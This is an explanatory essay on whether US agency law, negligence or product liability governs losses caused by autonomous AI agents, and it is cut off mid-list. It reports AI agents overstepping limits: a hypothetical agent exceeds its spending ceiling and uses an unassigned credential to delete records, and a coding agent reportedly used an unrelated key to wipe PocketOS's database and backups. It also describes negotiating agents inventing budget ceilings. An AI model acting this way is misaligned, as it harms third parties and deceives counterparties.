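# Agency law applied to autonomous AI agents

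## The basic law of agency and product liability, and what an AI agent is

Agency law governs what happens when one person acts for another. It is part of the common law, which judges build up case by case. If a shop manager orders stock, the owner has to pay for it, even if the owner never spoke to the seller. If a delivery driver on the job hits a cyclist, the employer will usually have to compensate the cyclist. Judges developed these rules long ago, with human agents in mind.

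Companies now hand similar work to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little human involvement. The term comes from computer science and does not indicate legal status. When an AI agent makes a bad deal or deletes someone's files, somebody has to bear the loss. One approach borrows from agency law and treats the company that runs the software roughly as an employer. The other treats the software as a tool and assigns liability to a person who used it carelessly or a company that sold it in a defective state. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the question of who is legally responsible for an AI agent in the United States "remains unsettled".

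### Principal, agent and third party

Agency involves three parties. The agent acts on behalf of the principal, which may be a person or a company, and the third party is anyone else who deals with the agent or is harmed by what the agent does. *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2011) gives the example of a supermarket chain (the principal) that hires a consultant (the agent) to choose new cash registers and arrange their purchase from a seller (the third party).

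US courts usually start from the definition of agency in the Restatement (Third) of Agency. This is a summary of common-law rules by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors. Courts find a Restatement persuasive but need not follow it. Under § 1.01, agency arises when a principal "manifests assent" to another person acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and that person agrees to do so (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006).

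Both parties must assent to an agency relationship, and courts judge assent by outward signs. Kleinberger gives the example of Henry II, who asked in frustration whether no one would rid him of Thomas Becket. Four barons acted on his words and killed the archbishop. Kleinberger considers them the king's agents whatever he privately meant, because a reasonable listener could have understood his words as a request. The parties need not sign a contract, pay anything or use the word "agent", and a clause denying agency does not prevent it if the facts amount to agency.

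Because an agent acts on the principal's behalf, the agent owes a duty of loyalty and must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Lawyers call an agent a fiduciary because of this duty. Control means that the principal has the right to give instructions during the job, even if they never do, and that the agent must follow any lawful instructions.

*An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) divides the consequences of agency into inward-looking ones, the duties that principal and agent owe each other, and outward-looking ones, which concern third parties. The question of who pays when an AI agent goes wrong is mostly outward-looking, because the person claiming money is usually a third party, such as a seller, a customer or a stranger.

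### Deals and wrongs

Whether an agent's deal with a third party binds the principal is easily confused with whether the principal has to pay for harm that the agent wrongfully caused. The answers can differ for the same agent and principal. A lawyer with the client's permission can sign a settlement that binds the client, but the client does not ordinarily pay if the lawyer knocks down a pedestrian on the way to court. Kleinberger therefore warns against asking whether X is Y's agent in general, instead of whether X is Y's agent for the purpose of a particular consequence.

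Whether a deal binds the principal depends on the agent's authority. An agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has told the agent. An agent has apparent authority when the principal has led the third party to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized. Suppose a company gives someone the title of purchasing manager but privately forbids her to spend more than $1,000. A seller who reasonably relies on the title may still be able to hold the company to a larger order. If the agent had neither kind of authority, the principal can still accept the deal afterwards. Lawyers call this ratification, and it makes the deal binding from the start.

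Whether a contract was formed also depends on contract law. In another of Kleinberger's examples, Hadley sues Baxendale over an oral contract and admits that only Baxendale's clerk agreed to it. A court would use agency law to decide whether the clerk's words count as Baxendale's, and contract law to decide whether those words, coming from Baxendale, would be enough to form a contract.

Whether a principal is liable for an agent's wrongs depends mainly on whether the agent is an employee. Under respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of employment. This is called vicarious liability, or liability for another's wrong without fault of one's own. The employer must pay even if it chose and trained the employee carefully.

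Under the Restatement, an agent is an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, how the agent does the work. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' torts does not usually cover independent contractors, who are hired to produce a result and whose way of working the hirer has no right to control. It also does not cover what an employee does in an "independent course of conduct", the Restatement's term for conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

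### Carelessness and defective products

These wrongs are torts, which are acts or omissions that harm a person or property and for which courts give a remedy, usually money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg.

Negligence is the tort of causing harm through carelessness. The person suing must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of injury the courts recognise. The defendant is typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated. Courts are also less willing to hear negligence claims for pure economic loss, such as lost revenue where nobody is hurt and nothing is broken. This could matter a good deal for AI agents, since much of what they can damage is money or data.

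A principal can also be liable for its own negligence, which is separate from its liability for an agent's conduct under respondeat superior. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) discusses negligent hiring, where a principal takes on an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision, where the principal fails to take reasonable care in overseeing the agent's work.

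Strict liability applies regardless of how careful the defendant was. Its best-known use is product liability, which lets a person injured by a defective product recover from the commercial seller without proving carelessness. One reason for this rule is that a business can often bear or insure the loss more easily than a consumer. A product can be defective in its manufacture (this one item came out wrong), its warnings or instructions, or its design. A design defect affects every copy, and in US law the claimant usually shows it by pointing to a reasonable safer design that the maker could have used. Software is hard to fit into these rules because, as Gabison and Xian note, it has features of both a product and a professional service. When a service causes harm, courts usually ask only whether the provider took reasonable care.

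Under both vicarious liability and product liability, a company may have to pay damages without having been careless. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee committed a tort, whereas a company can be liable for a defective product even if nobody behaved badly. If an AI agent takes the employee's place, it is not obvious what would count as the tort.

### What AI agents do and who stands behind them

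An AI agent consists of a language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, and surrounding software called scaffolding. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes how they work together. A person supplies a goal in ordinary words, and the model breaks it into smaller tasks. The scaffolding gives the model access to stored information and to outside tools, such as a search engine, a company's database or a payment system, and the result of each step feeds into the next. Some tools require credentials, the passwords or digital keys that open an account, and an AI agent that has them can carry out a financial transaction by itself. Kolt contrasts a chatbot, which can produce instructions for a phishing campaign (tricking people online into giving up their details), with an AI agent, which can run the campaign.

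AI agents differ in how much people take part in their work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent products as of the end of 2025 and graded them from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Business agents often ran at levels 3 to 5 once a company had set them up. An incoming email or a change in a database could start an agent, and on six platforms no human took part while the agent worked.

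Several companies may be involved in building and using a single AI agent. The developer builds the agent or the model under it. The deployer puts the agent to work for its own purposes. The user gives the agent instructions and may be an employee of the deployer or, with a personal shopping agent, the deployer itself. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a kit that lets customers assemble their own AI agents from templates, using models from OpenAI. HubSpot and OpenAI are then both developers, and the customer is the deployer. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product in which neither the platform nor the business customer fully controls or sees what the other contributed. The platform cannot foresee every use of the agent, and the customer cannot inspect the model.

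Suing the AI agent itself is pointless because, as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz observe, it cannot pay damages or appear in court. Whether it can be an agent in the legal sense is disputed. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the Restatement, regards it as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", a description Mik (2026) quotes with approval in *A Warning on Agentic AI*.

Since the AI agent cannot pay, a liability rule can change its behaviour only by changing what people build, buy and supervise. An agent is controllable if people can limit its permissions, see and trace its actions, and stop it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products they studied, and no documented stop option for four that ran autonomously. For 12, they found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the customer reached a usage cap. They worked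 mainly from public documents, so some of the missing controls may exist but be unpublished. On some business platforms, though, the only options were to stop every AI agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

### A purchasing agent that goes wrong

Suppose a parts distributor buys a purchasing agent from a developer, puts it to work, and tells it to keep each order under $50,000. Three things then happen:

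- (a) The AI agent orders 1,000 units from a seller at $80 each, $80,000 in all.
- (b) It promises a customer a $600 refund that company policy forbids.
- (c) It uses a credential that nobody gave it for the task and deletes a supplier's stock records, a loss of $400,000.

It is now ordinary for companies to let AI agents buy and negotiate for them. In November 2026 Amazon began letting companies give AI agents a budget on AWS Marketplace, where businesses buy software, and set rules for which purchases need a person's approval. In *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026), an AWS vice president said that a company could let its agents buy some categories of product entirely on their own, and that the buyer was responsible for setting the limits. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes larger deals, in which Walmart, Maersk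 and Vodafone use AI to negotiate supplier contracts at scale, and calls the terms binding without explaining what makes them binding.

The $80,000 order is $30,000 over the ceiling, so the argument starts with actual authority, meaning what the distributor's instruction permitted. If the instruction did not cover the order, the seller may rely on what the distributor had led the seller to believe about the AI agent's powers. If the distributor sells half of the parts before complaining, the seller can also argue that the distributor ratified the order.

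In the refund case, the customer's perspective matters more, because the customer may never have seen the policy and may know only what the distributor's own system wrote. This raises the question of apparent authority, and Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects customers in that position to argue that the AI agent's statements are the company's.

The supplier never agreed to the deletion, so it needs a tort claim to get compensation. It could argue that the distributor should be treated like an employer, and the two sides would then dispute whether the deletion fell within something like the scope of employment. It could also sue without relying on agency law, either the distributor for negligence, perhaps for leaving the credential within the agent's reach, or the developer for a design defect. Any of these claims would raise the question of whether the lost stock records count as property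 damage or pure economic loss.

Something close to the deletion in the example has already happened. In April 2026 a coding agent from the company Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, together with its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. According to an account by the head of PocketOS, Jer Crane, in the AI Incident Database, the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task. It then used an unrelated digital key that carried blanket authority over the systems of PocketOS's infrastructure provider, including the authority to delete. The provider helped PocketOS recover. However, PocketOS had deployed the agent itself and the data was its own, whereas the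 supplier in the example is an outsider who had no say in which AI agent the distributor bought or which keys the agent could use.

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that there are essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the models. The example shows why the developer matters. The distributor chose the $50,000 limit, but the developer's design largely determined whether the software enforced the limit or merely included it in the agent's instructions. A rule that makes only the distributor pay will affect the developer indirectly, through customers' demands and contracts. A product claim can reach the developer directly, but the victim then has to prove something about the design of software they have probably never seen. The next questions are whether agency law or product liability and negligence deals better with the order, the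 refund and the deletion, and which gives the companies involved stronger reasons to build controllable agents.

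## Whether software can be an agent in law

The Restatement excludes software from agency. Under comment e to § 1.04, only a person can be a principal or an agent, meaning someone who can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. The comment also rules out animals and inanimate objects, as Seng and Tan (2021) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*. Its sentence on software reads: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." An instrumentality is a tool, so a program's acts count as the acts of whoever uses it.

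Kolt describes an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be legal agents, but adds two qualifications. The comment's words "at present" suggest that better technology could lead to a different rule. The comment also relies on a single article, by Joseph Sommer, and omits earlier scholars who disagreed. One of them, John Fischer, argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent if a principal uses it in the same way.

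DeMott, who drafted the Restatement, has not changed position. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), the article that Mik reviews, DeMott concludes that an AI agent is "not the common law agent of either" its developer or its user. The tool's complexity and its ability to run independently make no legal difference.

### What the law requires of an agent

In Mik's summary, DeMott starts from the usual elements of agency, which are consent, the principal's control and the agent's fiduciary duty. DeMott adds that principal and agent must both be persons, and that an agent must have assets because it is liable for losses caused to the principal or third parties. Some of these are conditions for an agency relationship to exist, while others are duties that follow from it or usual traits of human agents.

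Control is the easiest requirement for an AI agent to meet. The distributor in the running example had the right to instruct its purchasing agent, and used that right when it set the $50,000 limit. The software exceeded the limit, but a human agent who disobeys instructions is still an agent.

Consent is a harder question. Courts judge a human agent's consent by outward signs, and software gives such signs when it answers an instruction with a plan and then places the orders. Gervais and Nay argue more broadly in *The Phantom Agent* that intent in law has never been simply a report on someone's state of mind. One of their examples is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia court enforced the written sale of a farm although the seller, Zehmer, insisted that he had been joking, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed to the buyer that he was serious. But Zehmer already had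 the legal capacity to sell a farm, and outward signs of consent do not create capacity in a party that lacks it.

Seng and Tan add that even a child must understand enough to consent to the agency and to do the act in question. In 2021 they thought software fell short because no existing system could handle an arbitrarily wide variety of tasks, including new ones. That part of their argument is out of date. Gervais and Nay ran 50 trials in which AI agents faced repeated engineered failures during a coding task. The agents almost never repeated a failed command, and none drifted from the assigned goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, AI agents proposed terms that appeared nowhere in their instructions and made up budget ceilings as a bargaining tactic. Software that can do this can probably handle the judgment involved in buying parts, but it still has not taken on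 a legal duty, as a human agent does by consenting.

Loyalty raises a similar problem. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper written for a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that an AI agent's loyalty is always divided. The company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the product's developer and the user all impose rules on it, and for safety reasons the developer's instructions override the user's. The paper argues that removing these safeguards would produce an "AI henchman", a term it borrows from other scholars for an agent that carries out even illegal commands.

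This describes AI agents well, but divided loyalty does not stop a human from being an agent. A purchasing manager who takes bribes from a seller is still the company's agent, which is why the company can sue her. So the legal question is whether an AI agent can *owe* a duty of loyalty, however badly it performs that duty. Seng and Tan find it difficult to see how software code could owe such a duty or how a user could enforce it. *Agents Aren't Agents* similarly distinguishes programming software to act dutifully from imposing a legal duty on it.

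Requiring an agent to have assets goes too far if it means the agent must be able to pay. A delivery driver with no savings is still an employee, and vicarious liability is most useful to an injured cyclist when the driver has no money. Software differs from the driver because it cannot owe a debt at all.

This creates a practical problem for third parties. Someone who claims to act for a principal implicitly promises the third party that they have authority to do so, a promise lawyers call the warranty of authority. If a human purchasing manager had placed the $80,000 order and the distributor had escaped it because the manager lacked authority, the seller could have sued the manager for breaking that promise. Seng and Tan observe that software cannot make the promise or pay damages for breaking it. Suing the distributor for the breach instead would treat it as both principal and agent,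 while suing the developer would treat a company that merely supplied software as its customer's agent.

Consent, loyalty and liability for wrongs therefore all require the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, which software lacks. The case against legal agency depends on this premise. Mik stresses that legal capacity comes from a decision by the legislature, not from technical sophistication, so improving the software will not supply it.

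### Software as an instrument

Even if software cannot be a legal agent, its user may still be legally responsible for what it does. Seng and Tan explain why with an illustration from the Restatement. An owner trains a dog to fetch beer from a neighbourhood store, and pays the store later. If the dog then fetches beer without any command, the owner still has to pay. This result doesn't depend on the dog being an agent, because in law the owner bought the beer and used the dog to do it.

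Courts have long accepted that people can make contracts through machines. In *McCaughn v. American Meter Co.* (1933), a US court held that a coin-operated device could make a contract to sell gas without any human taking part. In *Thornton v. Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English court held that a garage owner made a contract with a driver when the machine at the entrance issued a ticket. US statutes on electronic agents start from the same assumption.

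When software harms someone, Seng and Tan would hold the user liable in negligence for its own failure to take care in selecting, testing, operating and monitoring the software. *Agency Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, also adopts the instrumentality view. It calls the agency problem "overstated" and argues that treating AI systems as instrumentalities puts the right duties on the people who develop and operate them.

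The instrumentality view is simple, but it has no obvious limit. If whatever a tool does is its user's act, the $80,000 order is the distributor's order and the $50,000 ceiling does not matter. The distributor would have to seek relief under contract law. In *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall* (2004), a Singapore court found that a website's automatic confirmations had formed contracts to sell laser printers at low prices, but released the seller because the prices were a mistake. The distributor would have a weaker case because it paid an ordinary price for ordinary parts, and the seller could not have known from the order that something was wrong.

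### The case for treating software as an agent

Chopra and White make the best-known case for the other side in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Companies use software to enter into contracts because they do not want to make every decision themselves, so the software may choose something the company would not have chosen. Agency law already deals with such choices through the concept of authority. Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, adds that agency law expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to act directly against instructions.

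Chopra and White also deny that an agent needs full legal capacity. A child can make a contract that binds a parent, even though the child could not make it for herself. They conclude that the law could let software bind its operator without making the software a person. They also point out that the law already treats companies and ships as artificial persons, and argue for the legal personhood of artificial agents.

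Seng and Tan reply that people stand behind every ship and company. They also note that in the Restatement's example of a child who shops online with a parent's permission, the child is the parent's agent. The Restatement expressly denies that the computer is one too, because it is not a person. The example shows only that an agent need not be able to make the contract for herself, since a child still has legal rights and duties.

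Chopra and White's argument is stronger for the part of agency law that governs relations between the principal and third parties. The seller's $80,000 claim is against the distributor, and it would work the same way whether or not the purchasing agent had rights of its own. A legislature or court could adopt that part of agency law for software without contradiction. The part that governs relations between principal and agent would not work, because the distributor cannot sue its own software for disobedience.

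The two sides also disagree about old cases on machines. Chopra and White argue that treating machines as instruments led US courts to inconsistent results. In one case they cite, a court refused to treat a coin-operated locker as having taken custody of a parcel. In another, a court held that a bag dropped into a bank's night depository did not make the bank the customer's debtor. Seng and Tan read the cases differently. In the locker case, the question was whether the locker company had exclusive control of the contents, and the court was not satisfied that it did. In the depository case, the court found that the bank had taken custody of the bag, but held that the bank had to do something further before it owed the customer a debt. On this reading, the courts disagreed about what kind of transaction had taken place, but accepted that a machine could carry it out. Seng and Tan's reading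 is more convincing because it explains both results without giving the machine any legal role.

Chopra and White's argument about errors is more important for AI agents. They imagine someone who uses eBay's software to bid in an auction up to a maximum price. Three things can go wrong:

- The user enters the wrong maximum, which Chopra and White call a specification error.
- The software makes a contract that the user did not authorise and objects to, an induction error.
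- A fault in the software or hardware stops the user's rules from having their intended effect, a malfunction error.

They argue that if the software is merely the user's tool, the user is primarily liable for all of these. If it is a legal agent, the user still pays for entering the wrong maximum. But if the software makes an unauthorised contract or malfunctions, whoever bears the loss at first can recover it from eBay, which has the most control over the software.

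Seng and Tan answer that an online auction involves several pieces of software, which serve the bidder, the seller and eBay. They hold eBay responsible for malfunctions as the overall developer and operator, without relying on agency law. But they leave the risk of unauthorised contracts with the bidder or the seller, depending on whose software or settings caused the problem.

The classification affects who bears the loss from the $80,000 order. If the developer sold software that was supposed to block orders over $50,000, the order looks like a malfunction, and the developer should bear the loss on either theory. If the limit was only a sentence in the AI agent's instructions, the order looks more like an unauthorised contract. Chopra and White would still let the loss pass to whoever has the most control over the software, while Seng and Tan would probably leave it with the distributor.

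### Borrowing the rules without the status

Other scholars accept that software is not a legal person but still apply agency law to it. Gervais and Nay call AI systems "non-personal agents" and separate status (whether the system is a legal person) from attribution (whose conduct its behavior legally counts as). Personhood brings a bundle of rights and duties at once, while attribution can vary with the purpose. For example, a court might treat an AI agent's negotiating tactics as the company's for a contract claim without finding that the company had criminal intent. A human or a company remains responsible throughout.

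Gervais and Nay would make attribution depend on factors such as how independently the system acts, whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. They expect greater autonomy to shift more risk to the principal, because someone who delegates discretion to a system takes the risk of how the system uses it.

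Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so Chesterman thinks agency law stops being useful just when an AI agent is most autonomous. Each argument fits a different kind of instruction. If the distributor had told its AI agent to get the best terms it could, a surprising order would probably fall within that broad instruction, as Gervais and Nay suggest. But the distributor set a ceiling, and the AI agent's independence led it to exceed its authority.

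Gervais and Nay go too far when they describe agency and respondeat superior as doctrines that "already do this work". A US court that follows comment e would have to extend these doctrines to software and explain why.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that a company might escape the many legal rules that depend on intent by replacing people with software that has no intentions. They propose that the law use objective standards instead. It should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and should hold the people who use it to standards such as reasonable care. In their view, nobody should get a "reduced duty of care" by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

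That principle is attractive in the deletion case. If a clerk had used someone else's password to wipe the supplier's stock records, the supplier could have argued that the distributor was liable as the clerk's employer. It seems odd for the supplier to lose that argument because the distributor used an AI agent instead of a clerk. But Ayres and Balkin use agency as an analogy and do not rely on it alone. When a language model makes up a crime and attributes it to a real person, they compare the model to a defectively designed product and reject the comparison with a careless journalist.

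Kolt uses agency law more modestly, as an "analytic lens" for finding problems with AI agents, such as unclear authority or divided loyalty, and does not examine whether courts can apply it to them directly. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, turn this into advice for engineers. They treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for technical solutions. An API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another, can refuse a request that a human agent would only have been forbidden to make. For example, the purchasing agent's payment system could reject any order over $50,000. Desai and Riedl also find that computer science has no equivalent of the fiduciary duty of loyalty, and want developers to train AI models with that duty in mind.

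Mik reports that DeMott warns against this kind of borrowing because selective analogies risk "unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics" that give it meaning. But DeMott accepts that some agency rules, notably apparent authority, could help third parties who deal with a tool that a company holds out as its representative. Mik thinks applying these rules may be redundant if the company is already responsible for its tools.

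### What the distributor would be taken to know

If AI agents became legal agents, other agency rules would apply too. DeMott's main example is imputed knowledge. Under § 5.03 of the Restatement, the law treats a principal as having notice of facts that its agent knows, provided they are material to the agent's duties. Without this rule, a company could protect itself by keeping bad news from reaching its senior managers.

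Suppose the purchasing agent processes 20,000 pages of suppliers' documents and emails before it places the order. One page is a safety notice warning that the parts crack when hot. Another mentions that the seller's sales manager is getting divorced. No employee of the distributor reads either page. The distributor resells the parts without a warning, and one injures a customer.

If the AI agent were a legal agent, the customer could argue that the distributor knew about the cracks, because the safety of parts is material to the job of buying them. The law would not treat the distributor as knowing about the divorce, which is not material to that job. But the materiality test would exclude much less if the AI agent had a broader job, such as running the whole supply chain, and software can process far more documents than an employee.

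It is also unclear what it means for software to know something. The word could cover the documents the AI agent opened for this order, everything in the databases it had access to, or whatever the underlying model learned in training. Mik fears that companies could be held responsible for all material information their AI agents processed or inferred, and perhaps for what the agents could reasonably have inferred.

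DeMott suggests that imputed knowledge could "simplify litigation" and make the opacity of AI agents less of an obstacle to claimants. Mik responds that the rule works with knowledge in human brains, and that extracting knowledge from the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts) is technically difficult. This is a good objection to imputing what a model learned in training. It is much weaker for the safety notice, because a log showing that the AI agent opened the notice is better evidence than a claimant usually has of what an employee read.

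On the instrumentality view, the customer would have to show that the distributor itself received the notice or should have found it, which might be easy if the notice was in the company's inbox. Imputed knowledge would help the customer more, but it could lead the distributor to make the AI agent easier to control or harder to trace. The distributor could reduce its exposure by limiting which files the agent can open, or by keeping fewer logs so that nobody could prove what the agent had opened.

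### Legal personality

Since personhood is a legal status, a legislature could grant it to software. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed a specific legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, with individual registration and compulsory insurance, but the proposal failed.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, returned to the idea of granting AI legal personality in its 2025 discussion paper *AI and the Law*, but made no proposals for reform. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission thought it unclear whether any AI system was yet advanced enough, but expected the option to get more attention if the technology progressed quickly.

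The Commission's reasons for granting AI systems legal personality included filling gaps in liability, giving the systems an incentive to avoid liability, and encouraging innovation by separating developers from liability. Its reasons against included the danger that developers would use AI systems as "liability shields" and the difficulty of letting software hold funds to pay claims. Separating developers from liability might encourage innovation, but it is hard to distinguish from shielding them unfairly. Legal personality would also leave basic questions open, such as whether a court should compare an AI system that owed a duty of care with a reasonable human professional, whose skills it might exceed in some respects and fall short of in others.

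Idaho barred legal personhood for artificial intelligence in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Because the Restatement defines an agent as a person, an AI agent cannot be a legal agent under that definition in either state. A company can still be liable for what its AI agent does.

Company law offers a partial way round the problem. Gervais and Nay point out that in several US states an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company is a legal person, so it could agree to act as the distributor's agent and use the software as its tool. Arbel and co-authors (2026) propose a similar new entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. They expect that AI systems would try to protect the resources they need for their goals, and that A-corps would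 therefore respond rationally to the threat of liability.

An A-corp could meet the objection that software has no assets, but only if its owners put enough money into it. An A-corp with $1,000 could cover little of a supplier's $400,000 loss. Shruti Rajagopalan raises a different objection in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the law should focus on enforcement.

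### Three separate claims

Arguments about agency law and AI often conflate three claims: that AI agents are legal agents, that courts should apply some agency rules to them by analogy, and that agency rules are unnecessary because an AI agent's acts are already its user's acts (the instrumentality view). The first claim is wrong under the Restatement and would be right only if the law changed. The unresolved dispute is between the other two.

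The choice may make little difference to the $600 refund. If the software is a tool, the distributor itself made the promise, and if apparent authority applies by analogy, the distributor may well be bound too.

The choice matters more for the $80,000 order. Agency rules would let the distributor rely on the $50,000 limit, unless the seller could show apparent authority or ratification. On the instrumentality view, the distributor would have no such defence, because a tool cannot hold authority and so cannot exceed it.

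Agency rules could hurt the distributor in the case of the deleted stock records. Under the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' torts, the supplier might recover the $400,000 even if the distributor had chosen and supervised the software well, provided a court could find a tort without a legal person to commit it. If the court instead treated the software as an instrument, the supplier would have to prove negligence. A court that applies the employer rule in the supplier's favor will find it hard to explain why the distributor cannot rely on the limits on an agent's authority.

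## Actual authority and the contracts AI agents make

If a court let the distributor use agency rules to defend against the seller's $80,000 claim, it would start with actual authority, which depends on the dealings between the distributor and the AI agent. The seller's beliefs matter for apparent authority, and the distributor's later conduct matters for ratification, but neither can create actual authority.

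### How an agent has to read its instructions

Under § 2.01 of the Restatement, actual authority depends on what the agent, when acting, reasonably believes the principal wants, and the principal can communicate its wishes through words or conduct. Authority is express when the principal names the act, as when a manager tells a buyer to order 500 brake pads from a particular factory. Under § 2.02, the buyer also has implied authority to do what the instruction implies and whatever is necessary or incidental to the manager's objectives, such as arranging delivery.

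If the buyer knows what the manager meant by the instruction, that meaning governs, even if the words could mean something else. Otherwise she must read the words as a reasonable person in her position would, given the context and her duty of loyalty.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for no more than $100. UPS would charge $95 and the US Postal Service $75. The principal did not name a carrier, so the agent can choose, and Riedl and Desai think UPS would be a reasonable choice if the mail had been unreliable lately. An agent who spent $150 would probably exceed their authority and have to pay the extra $50.

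Computer scientists call this problem under-specification. Nobody can list every acceptable and unacceptable way to reach a goal, so an AI system may achieve the goal as written in a way its user never wanted. Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values when the stated goal is incomplete. They mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. An instruction to buy groceries might imply "at the best cost", but that gives the agent little guidance just after a bird flu outbreak, when it has to weigh a high price against leaving the user without a staple food.

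The comparison is useful but limited, because developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless to every customer, while actual authority depends on what one principal wants. A well-aligned model may still not know whether this distributor treats $50,000 as a rough guide or an absolute limit. A human agent who might have to pay the extra $50 also has a reason to ask first. Software has no money at stake, so the developer has to design it to ask.

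### What the distributor told its AI agent

The distributor's instructions would probably be in several places. The sentence about $50,000 might be in the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before any particular task. The payment tool might have its own limit. Employees also send the AI agent messages, and its stored records show which orders they approved or questioned in the past. All of this would count in determining the AI agent's actual authority because it comes from the distributor. A statement on a seller's website that the AI agent's limit had gone up would not count, because a third party cannot create actual authority.

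On these facts alone, the $80,000 order is unauthorised, even though the price was fair and the distributor needed the parts. "Under $50,000" cannot reasonably mean $80,000, and implied authority fills gaps in an instruction without overriding an express limit.

Slightly different facts would make the case harder. Suppose a stock manager had told the AI agent that morning to get 1,000 units by Friday, and the order would then have cost $45,000. By the afternoon the same order would cost $80,000, so the AI agent could not follow the manager's instruction without exceeding the ceiling. Or suppose employees had seen three earlier orders of about $70,000 and said nothing. A human buyer might reasonably conclude that the company no longer enforced the ceiling.

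If an instruction is truly ambiguous, the principal usually bears the risk. In *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872), an English merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius and allowed them 50 tons more or less if that helped them find a suitable ship. They sent about 400 tons in one ship, intending to send more later, and he refused it. The House of Lords held that he had to accept the sugar because the agents had acted in good faith on a reasonable reading of his order.

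The English Court of Appeal qualified this rule in *European Asian Bank v. Punjab and Sind Bank (No 2)* (1983). An agent who can see that an instruction is ambiguous may have to ask what it means, especially when modern communications make asking easy. It is very easy for an AI agent to ask. If its log shows that it detected the conflict between the stock manager's message and the ceiling but placed the order anyway, a court should be reluctant to find actual authority.

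An AI agent could also stay within the literal terms of the ceiling but defeat its purpose, by placing two $40,000 orders, each for 500 units, a minute apart. A reasonable buyer would understand that the ceiling is meant to limit how much the company commits without a person's approval, so the split order would probably be unauthorised too.

Section 2.01 is difficult to apply to software because its test refers to what the agent believes. A court could instead ask what a reasonable person with the same messages and records would have understood. This would leave the risk of ambiguity with the distributor, which is sensible if the distributor wrote the instructions, but less so if the developer supplied half of the system prompt.

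The seller might still be able to enforce part of an unauthorised order. Under § 164 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958), if a contract exceeds the agent's authority only in amount, the third party can hold the principal to the authorised amount by promptly offering to accept it. The seller could then insist on selling 624 units at $80 each, for a total of $49,920.

### Automated contracts without agency law

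The seller may not need agency law. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a driver's car insurance had lapsed because he had not paid the premium. He paid after an accident, and State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. State Farm objected that its own rules did not allow this. A federal appeals court wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held the company to the reinstatement.

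That helps the seller, since State Farm's internal rules protected the company no better than a secret spending limit would. But the court reasoned that a computer operates on the information and directions its human programmers give it, and attributed the reinstatement to mistakes by State Farm's employees. The distributor can reply that its employees gave the right instruction and the software did not follow it.

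Legislatures later wrote the same approach into statute. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. The purchasing agent easily fits this definition. The drafters' official comments describe an electronic agent, despite its name, as a tool of the person who uses it.

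Three sections matter here:

- Under § 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual.
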